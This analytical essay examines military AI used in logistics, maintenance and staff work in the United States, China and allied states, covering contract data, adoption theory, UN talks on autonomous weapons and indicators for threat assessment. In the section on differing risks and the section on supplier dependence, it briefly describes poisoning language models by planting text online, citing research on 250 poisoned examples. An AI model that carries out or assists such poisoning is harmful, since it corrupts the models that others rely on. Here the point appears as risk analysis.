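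Office work is easier to measure because it produces thousands of similar cases. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, August 2026) reports that the Army's Human Resources Command had approved AI agents from the software company Salesforce. The command could give the agents to some offices six months before others, then compare how long soldiers wait for an answer, how often the answer is wrong and how many staff each office needs. To show an effect on the force, it would also have to record what the staff did with the time they saved.

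The Air Force collected data on its planners' performance and workload during DASH-2, so the armed forces know how to run parts of such a test. Publishing the results may be harder than running it. In November the Pentagon gave its chief AI office, which runs GenAI.mil, a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have since urged the office to share as much information with the public as it used to.

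## Which countries gain from AI in support work

The United States has published far more about AI in supply, repair and staff work than any other country, so most of the evidence describes American gains. Whether those gains change the military balance depends on what China and other countries gain from the same technology.

### Money, organisation and adoption

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains why some armed forces benefit from an innovation and others don't. It starts with two requirements, money and organisational change. The money needed depends partly on the price of the hardware and whether a commercial version exists. An innovation is harder to adopt if it challenges what a military sees as its main job, or threatens the status of people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

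Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and first used carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. Support software fits into it roughly as follows:

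| | Little change in how people work | Much change in how people work |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads quickly, so nobody leads for long (a language model for office paperwork) | Flexible organisations gain most (shared stock records across all units) |
| **Expensive** | Rich countries gain most (a targeting platform such as Maven) | Few countries succeed, and they keep their lead (aircraft carriers) |

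Maven is expensive for software. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). But Horowitz expected it to be fairly easy to adopt, because analysing drone video faster doesn't threaten any powerful group of officers.

The American record fits the theory well. Maven and GenAI.mil spread quickly, while the Air Force's attempt to merge its supply systems failed after eight years. Still, Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture can be circular, because it is easy to call an organisation flexible once it has succeeded. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), two contributors raise a similar objection to Ding's theory, under which the United States has an advantage because it trains more ordinary AI engineers.

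Horowitz did not settle how long the leaders' advantage would last, but he expected commercial AI to spread fast and AI from military research to give its first developer a longer lead. Language models have spread fast so far, and both the American and Chinese armed forces are using commercial ones. Where that is true, a country can gain a lasting advantage mainly from things it can't buy, such as good records and procedures that let people act on them.

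### What China's contracts show

The most detailed breakdown of Chinese purchases, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 18,354 public equipment contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) and state-owned arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. CSET judged that 343 of them involved AI or autonomy.

| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
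| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information operations and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Intelligence, logistics and command together account for 34% of the contracts, almost the same share as vehicles. Command alone accounts for only 4%, which is surprising because Chinese strategists expect AI to transform decision-making. CSET thinks the most important command projects are probably secret. If the PLA had awarded another 343 AI contracts in secret, and 30% of those were for command, command's share would rise to 17%.

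The table also counts every contract equally, whatever its value. Contracts with a listed value averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 would be worth about $82 million, and one large secret programme could be worth more than all of them combined.

CSET put the PLA's total spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. It cites estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. The lower Chinese figure comes from multiplying the PLA's $86 billion equipment budget by the share of public contracts that involved AI, about 1.9%. This rough method assumes that AI contracts are as large as other contracts, and that secret spending follows the same pattern as public spending.

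The table has no good American equivalent. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but Toh and Ayoub point out that this figure excludes AI for forecasting repairs, finding supply bottlenecks and automating office work. The military's inventories of its AI projects are secret. CSET compared 300 American AI contracts with 119 Chinese ones from the same months of 2020. It found that the two militaries gave similar attention to similar uses, and that neither seemed to be buying much AI for command.

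Newer Chinese records are larger but less informative about support work. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. They chose not to count the requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks, and they couldn't tell which had led to working systems. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied contracts the PLA had awarded. The number rose by 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Over the two years, 1,560 organisations won at least one. The PLA is buying more AI from a wide range of suppliers, but these records don't show how much of it is for supply or staff work.

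The United States and China are also hard to compare because they keep different things secret. American auditors report that the F-35's mission-capable rate has fallen to 44%, while China publishes no such figure for its own fighters. Anyone who compares American results with Chinese plans will probably underrate the United States.

### Shared warehouses and approval rules

Chinese military writing on AI concentrates on finding and hitting targets faster. But logistics also appears often in official military media, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 articles. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues caution that what PLA journals publish may not match what PLA units do.

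The PLA set up its Joint Logistic Support Force in 2016 to combine the supply systems of its separate services. Defense One's *Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (2025) describes the network the force is building, in which sensors report fuel levels in depots and codes identify individual items in warehouses. Bases lend tents and generators from shared stores, so visiting units don't have to bring their own. By late 2024 the trial warehouses held more than 100,000 items and had processed nearly 80,000 loans. In Tibet, units order supplies through an app that combines their requests into one delivery plan.

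Much of this is ordinary digitisation, and many of the details come from Chinese state media. But AI depends on this kind of groundwork, which the US Air Force failed to complete for its own supply system.

Changing the rules may matter more than any of the software. Chinascope's *PLA Introduces New Logistics Supply Model to Improve Material Support Efficiency* relays a report on pilot programmes that let units draw supplies from nearby stores, up to a quota, without going through several layers of approval. Suppose an order needs three approvals that take a day each, and delivery takes another day. Dropping the approvals would cut the wait from four days to one, while software that halved the delivery time would save only half a day.

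The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) argues that the system might not hold up in a major war. The system relies on civilian companies and constant data links, both of which an enemy could attack. Commanders still need many approvals to switch to another method of supply. China plans most of its large exercises on the assumption that communications will work, and it has not fought a war since 1979. American supply software has some of the same weaknesses, but Transcom's staff have used theirs during a war, although the enemy didn't attack their headquarters.

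AI could make Chinese supply more fragile. CSET quotes two PLA logistics officers who thought that with better information "it is not necessary to establish a large-scale resource reserve". Smaller reserves save money in peacetime, but they leave less to fall back on if an enemy cuts the network. General Reed, by contrast, wants American supply to send more before units ask for it. The two officers' opinion is not Chinese policy, though, and PLA publications also warn against depending too much on data networks.

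### Distance and factories

One argument for an American advantage is that large forces with long supply lines have the most to gain from better planning. The United States has to move most of its forces across an ocean, while a Chinese force attacking Taiwan would cross a strait about 100 miles wide. *Sustaining the Vanguard*, published by the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, notes that the PLA has organised its food supply for operations on or near Chinese territory, whereas the American system depends on commercial suppliers around the world.

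Whether a long route gains more depends on what the software improves. Consider a cargo ship that sails at 15 knots and spends four days in port on each round trip:

| Hypothetical case | 6,000-mile route | 100-mile route |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 37.3 days | 4.6 days |
| Round trip if software halves the time in port | 35.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Extra cargo delivered as a result | 6% | 78% |
| Sailing time to replace a wrong delivery | 17 days | 7 hours |

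Better forecasting helps the long route more, because sending the wrong part there causes a delay of weeks instead of hours. Faster loading and unloading helps the short route more, because its ships spend most of their time in port. Long supply lines therefore have the most to gain from only some kinds of support software.

The short route also has an advantage that software can't remove. Before any improvement, the same ship can deliver about eight times as much over 100 miles as over 6,000. An invasion of Taiwan could still be hard to supply, because ships in the strait would be within range of many more weapons and a lack of usable ports could limit deliveries however fast the ships sailed. But the United States would need a very large lead in support software to make up for the distance.

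China's factories may matter more than its software. Suppose both sides in a war use AI to forecast that they will soon run out of a certain missile part. The forecast is worth much more to a side whose factories can deliver more parts in six months than to one whose factories need three years. The United States waits about three and a half years for replacement Patriot interceptors. It also relies on Chinese components for cheap drones, so in a war with China it might be unable to act on an accurate forecast.

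The American advantage lies more in experience. US forces have used Maven in several conflicts and have wartime data that China lacks. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors worry about scarce data and about commanders who don't understand AI. Experience from bombing Iran or helping Ukraine may be less useful in a naval war with China, but China has no recent war to learn from.

### Models anyone can download

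Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Most Chinese AI companies release their models as open-weight, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

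The PLA wants such models for much the same staff work as the Pentagon does. In August 2025 one unit requested a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract key facts from documents, draft text and compare images. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes this request and several others. Few PLA tenders name a model so far. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen that named DeepSeek that year and one that named Qwen.

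A lead of three months is shorter than the time many armed forces take to put new software into use. What staff have at their desks depends on both:

months behind the best closed model = gap between the models + time to put the model into use

A military that downloads an open model three months behind the best and takes six months to put it into use is nine months behind. A rival with access to the best closed model is twelve months behind if it takes a year to approve it. Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues read required delivery within three to six months. This supports their view that the American lead in models doesn't guarantee a lead in using them, but it doesn't show that China is faster, because delivering a prototype is much easier than equipping a whole force. The lead in models could be longer if American companies gave the US government models they had not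 released to anyone else.

The same model may also help a weaker staff more than a stronger one. Suppose one side's officers produce sound plans 60% of the time and the other's 40%. If both adopt a tool that is right 90% of the time and follow its advice, the gap disappears. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But weak officers may be worse at noticing the tool's mistakes. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from using such advice well.

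Computing power could give the United States a more lasting lead than AI models. A model is free to download, but running it for a million people takes many chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed chips and other AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that Chinese alternatives don't yet meet all the PLA's needs. They argue that tighter export controls would slow the PLA down, although they can't tell how many American chips it uses.

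PLA researchers cited in Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* say DeepSeek's models need less computing power and can run on Chinese chips from Huawei. Other Chinese analysts report that one of the models sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice, and worry that an enemy could tamper with open-source software. Those faults matter less in routine support work, where clerks can correct many of the mistakes. Clerks can also use small models that run on modest hardware, so chip shortages would hold back China's intelligence analysis and war planning more than its paperwork.

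### Ukraine, small states and alliances

Adoption-capacity theory helps explain why Ukraine adopted new systems so fast. Its forces had few established programmes to protect and urgently needed anything that saved soldiers. They now approve uncrewed systems within weeks and have greatly expanded their use of ground robots to deliver supplies. But Ukraine has relied on its allies for some of its most advanced support software, such as Maven, which American staff operated on its behalf.

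Horowitz expected AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, Canada and many European countries, because it lets them replace scarce recruits with equipment. France called AI critical to its military superiority in a 2017 review. Israel paid for AI to predict rocket launches and analyse video, and Singapore was a leading investor in AI for its size. These examples show interest in AI, but not how much any of these countries gained from it in supply, maintenance or staff work.

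Some of what a military needs to adopt AI doesn't depend on its size, which puts small forces at a disadvantage that the theory doesn't stress. Suppose that any military needs 200 specialists to maintain its data and software, and that AI saves a tenth of its support staff. A force with 40,000 support staff would free 4,000 people, a net saving of 3,800, but a force with 1,600 would free only 160 and need 40 more people than before. Small states can do without many of these specialists by buying a finished system or sharing one with allies, but then they depend on whoever runs it.

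Sharing among allies is difficult. Linking each of the 32 NATO members' systems directly to every other would take 496 connections, while a common platform would need only 32. CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026) presents the alliance's rapid adoption of decision-support software as a lesson for Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. But CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* warns that members still have trouble exchanging data between their systems, which could leave them making decisions on old information. According to CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), the main obstacles to using such software in coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

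If the allies overcome those obstacles, the United States could gain more from AI in support work than China, which would probably fight with few allies or none. Much of that gain would come from reducing delays between allies, which a country fighting alone doesn't face.

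## Whether threat assessments should change

A threat assessment sets out what a rival's forces could do, how likely the rival is to use them and how much harm would follow. Official attention to military AI goes mostly to weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes American plans for a new command, and the longest-running United Nations talks on military AI also concern autonomous weapons. If supply, repair and staff work affect who can win a war, assessments that concentrate on swarms and autonomous targeting may leave out part of the danger.

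### What the weapons rules cover

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026). A Pentagon directive requires "human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each shot. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

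The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It calls for human judgement and control, limits on where and how long such weapons operate, and a way to switch them off.

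According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A supply robot would therefore count if it carried a gun that could choose targets and fire by itself. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have picked out and a general class of targets. If an operator sends a drone to attack any tank it finds, the drone chooses the target.

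| Use | Does the UN definition cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks any tank it finds | Yes | The drone chooses the target |
| Supply robot with a gun that can fire by itself | Yes | Its main job doesn't matter |
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has chosen | Probably not | A person chose the target |
| Maven's ranked list of targets | No | People approve and carry out the strikes |
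| Parts forecasts, delivery routes, repair advice and draft orders | No | They involve no weapon |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France reminded the other delegations that the expert group's text is not a treaty. The chair had dropped a paragraph because some governments objected to the word "shall". Austria regretted the loss because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

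In November the treaty's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

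Support software gets little attention in this forum. The phrase "military AI beyond weapons" appears only once in the September session's programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), in the title of a lunchtime side event. Other rules do apply to support software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the procedures have been in place since September. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. Such rules can make software safer, but a rival can't use them to judge how much stronger the software makes a force.

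### Different uses, different risks

Wood and colleagues argue that rules should address particular systems, because rules for "AI" in general may turn out "unworkable or downright foolish". They show how much the risks differ:

- A missile that guides itself over the last stretch raises mainly questions of reliability. The developers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its software on more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make less than ten hours of film. That is a rough measure, since 800,000 varied photographs can teach a model more than ten hours of continuous footage.
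- Software that recommends targets may tempt people to let it decide who dies.
- A program that listens to enemy radio traffic may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat.
- Maintenance software may recommend full repairs for vehicles that a commander expects to lose within days.
- An enemy could plant text on the internet to corrupt the language models that learn from it. Wood and colleagues cite research in which 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model.

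They call even back-office use of language models "highly risky". That seems too strong as a description of every task, since an error in a travel form does little damage. The figure of 250 shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out against a military model.

A safeguard that suits one use of AI can be wasteful in another. It makes sense to have a person approve every strike, but not every delivery estimate. The Defense Logistics Agency changed 165,000 of these estimates in March 2025, and spending a minute on each would have taken one person about a year and a half. Checking a random sample of a few thousand would have revealed a widespread error almost as well as checking them all.

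However, examining systems one at a time can miss dangers that arise when individually harmless systems are used together. For example, better parts forecasts, faster planning and shared stock records could together change when a state can start a war and how long it can fight. Three possible dangers are hidden preparations, misjudged strength and dependence on a single source. The first two are inferred from how supply and warning work, while the third has a recent example.

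### Preparing a war with fewer visible signs

An army about to attack usually moves fuel and ammunition forward, repairs vehicles in a hurry, calls up reservists and brings in extra planners. Foreign analysts look for these signs. AI in support work could make them fainter in four steps:

1. Forecasts show months ahead which supplies a campaign would use up.
2. The army adds them to its routine orders instead of placing a sudden rush of new ones.
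3. Vehicles already in good repair need less visible work before the attack.
4. A small staff with planning software prepares the operation, so fewer people know about it.

Suppose a border region normally receives 10,000 tons of military supplies a week. Analysts count trucks in satellite images and guess what is inside, so they can't be sure of any increase below 30%. An attack needs 60,000 extra tons. If the army delivers them in four weeks, traffic rises to 25,000 tons a week and the analysts notice. If it takes 24 weeks, traffic rises to only 12,500 tons a week, and the analysts can't be sure of a 25% increase.

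Most of the concealment here comes from building up slowly, which doesn't require AI. If better forecasts cut the extra supplies needed by a tenth, the build-up would take about 22 weeks instead of 24. AI might help more by spreading the orders among thousands of ordinary ones, but the army would still have to store the fuel and ammunition somewhere.

Measures that protect supplies can also make warnings of an attack less reliable. General Reed wants American deliveries to be less predictable so that an enemy can't easily ambush them. Suppose analysts can measure deliveries exactly and raise the alarm at 13,000 tons a week. If normal deliveries follow a bell curve around 10,000 tons with a standard deviation of 1,000, they will get a false alarm about once in 14 years. If deliberate irregularity doubles the standard deviation, they will get three or four a year. They may then ignore alarms,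 or mistake a routine delivery for preparations to attack.

Computer vision also helps analysts look for these signs. Some preparations would remain hard to hide, such as loading the many ships needed to invade Taiwan. Analysts would probably be more likely to miss the signs of a limited attack across a land border.

AI could also make it harder for rivals to judge how long a state can keep fighting. If an army has parts for 100 days and better maintenance cuts its use of them by a tenth, the parts will last about 111 days. A rival with supplies for 105 days that didn't know about the improvement would expect to outlast the army, but would run out first.

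### Strength that nobody can count

A satellite can photograph a fighter on a runway but can't show whether it will fly tomorrow. Suppose analysts count 100 fighters and estimate that 50–70% are fit to fly, and that each of those can make one or two sorties a day. The force could then fly anywhere from 50 to 140 sorties a day, a range of 90 that comes from uncertainty about support. If the rival bought 20 more fighters, analysts would see them, and the upper figure would rise by 28, less than a third of that range.

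A government that underestimates a rival's logistics and other support may start a war it can't win, while overestimating them may lead it to buy weapons it doesn't need, and the rival may respond by buying more of its own. Russia's leaders made similar mistakes in 2022, when they misjudged both Ukraine's resistance and their own army's ability to supply its troops.

Such mistakes can prevent a peaceful settlement even if both sides want to avoid a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory that each values at 100. One thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, the other thinks it has a 60% chance, and each expects to suffer losses worth 10 in the war. The first will accept no less than 60 and the second no less than 50, which together exceed the territory's value of 100. If both put the first state's chance at 60%, they would accept as little as 50 and 30, leaving 20 to bargain over.

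AI could widen such disagreements because each government sees its own test results but not its rival's. A leader may hear that a planning tool was right 97% of the time, as the best one was in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, without hearing that its makers had reformatted the data beforehand. A rival's underestimate is also hard to correct. A state can parade its missiles without revealing much that would help an enemy defeat them, but opening its stock records would show the enemy which depots to attack.

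### One supplier or one set of records

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Because American policy permits autonomous weapons, this would let the Pentagon use a company's model in them. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

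The Pentagon had reason to worry about a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. But a supplier also has reason to refuse a task it thinks its model can't perform safely, especially when the law doesn't prohibit it.

The dispute was over weapons and surveillance, but much of what the Pentagon stood to lose was AI's help with support work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the applications at issue. American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran at the time.

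A sudden loss of Claude might not have reduced the number of strikes, because even without it Maven could reportedly process more targets than American forces were hitting. The loss would probably have done more harm to planning and to the analysis of reports, for which there are no comparable figures.

The Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies help only if staff are ready to switch models. If an office has built 50 AI agents around one model and needs half a day to test each on another, switching will take one person 25 working days. A military can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw.

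Extra models give much less protection when they all rely on the same data. Suppose three models check a target record, and each misses an error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss an error once in 1,000 times. But if they all read the same out-of-date record, they may all make the same mistake. The staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab read an out-of-date record. Wood and colleagues point out that nearly all large language models are trained partly on the public internet, so text that an enemy planted there could affect models from several companies. False stock records would cause errors in any model that used them. A new photograph of the target or a physical count of the stock would be a better check than another model.

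### Why weapons may still deserve priority

Besides capability, threat assessments have to consider how much harm a system could do, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it could escalate a conflict. Autonomous weapons rank well above most support software on these three criteria. For example, a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill people at once, whereas a bad parts forecast may leave a truck idle for a month.

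In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a humanitarian case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using them would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a machine might not detect the change. The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus may carry soldiers for a while and then go back to carrying civilians.

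These weapons could also spread to police forces, armed groups, criminals and terrorists. Better forecasts of demand for spare parts would be much less dangerous if the same groups had them.

The ICRC paper doesn't discuss escalation, but armed drones could escalate a conflict before people can intervene. If two rivals' drones patrol the same strait and each returns fire within a second, they could exchange fire dozens of times in the minute an officer needs to work out what is happening. By contrast, people usually have hours or days to correct a bad supply plan.

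This is a strong argument for making autonomous weapons the priority in arms control. It also applies to software that recommends targets, which falls outside the UN definition although its mistakes can kill civilians. The ICRC's president used broader language at the Security Council in November, saying that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC (2026)).

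The argument is a much weaker reason to leave support work out of threat assessments. Diplomats can concentrate on the systems most likely to kill people unlawfully while intelligence analysts estimate how long a rival could keep fighting. An analyst who ignored depots and repair shops because they seemed harmless would get that estimate wrong.

Autonomous weapons may not be much easier to verify than support software. Two drones can look identical even if only one can choose its own targets. Definitions of autonomous weapons are also unsettled. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need updating.

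### Indicators of support capability

To estimate how many aircraft a rival can put into the air, an analyst doesn't need to know how much AI contributes. The best indicators therefore measure what a force does, preferably over many days. The indicators below are proposals, and their confidence ratings are rough judgements.

| Indicator | How outsiders could check it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties flown per day over at least ten days | Radar, satellites and radio signals | Fairly high, but only as a minimum |
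| Time ships spend in port | Satellite images and ship-tracking signals | High in peacetime |
| Time from an exercise order to the units' arrival | Satellite images, if the date of the order is known | Moderate |
| Output of missiles and spare parts | Factory activity, budgets and trade records | Moderate for missiles, low for small parts |
| Repeat orders for the same software | Public contracts | Low to moderate, because many contracts are secret |
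| Deliveries completed with the network cut | Intercepted messages, or invited observers | Low without observers |
| Ability to switch AI suppliers or data sources | Contracts, or a demonstration | Low |
| Number of AI users or agents | Official statements | Low, and a poor guide to fighting strength |

Analysts should watch an exercise for more than a few days because a force can prepare for a short display. Suppose a base with 50 aircraft flies 75 sorties on the first day. If it still flies 70 on the tenth day, its supply and repair are probably good. If it flies only 40, it may have saved up spare parts for the first few days. Analysts should also watch several bases at once, since an air force can keep one squadron flying by taking parts and mechanics from others.

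Even a long exercise shows only the minimum a force can do. If analysts estimated that a rival could fly between 50 and 140 sorties a day, and it then averaged 90 over a ten-day exercise, they could raise the lower figure to 90 but couldn't reduce the upper one, because the rival might have been holding back.

Repeat orders for maintenance software are more informative than first orders, because a larger second contract suggests that the software worked well enough to keep, not just that somebody wanted it. The second contract could also reflect only the supplier's political connections, so analysts should look for a matching improvement in readiness.

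How well an AI logistics system works when its network is cut may matter most in a major war, and it is among the hardest things to observe. A state that wanted to deter an attack could invite foreign observers to an exercise, cut its own network and let them count the deliveries. This would show them that the system keeps working but would not reveal the software or the stock records. A state that expected to do badly would have little reason to invite observers.

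A treaty limiting support software would be almost impossible to enforce, because the same program can plan deliveries to a hospital or an armoured brigade. States could more realistically agree to declare the total weight of military supplies entering a border region each month. They could still keep their routes secret and vary them to avoid ambushes. If the agreement included enough inspections to reduce the analysts' uncertainty from 30% to 10%, an army could hide no more than about 1,000 extra tons a week and would need more than a year to move 60,000 tons secretly.
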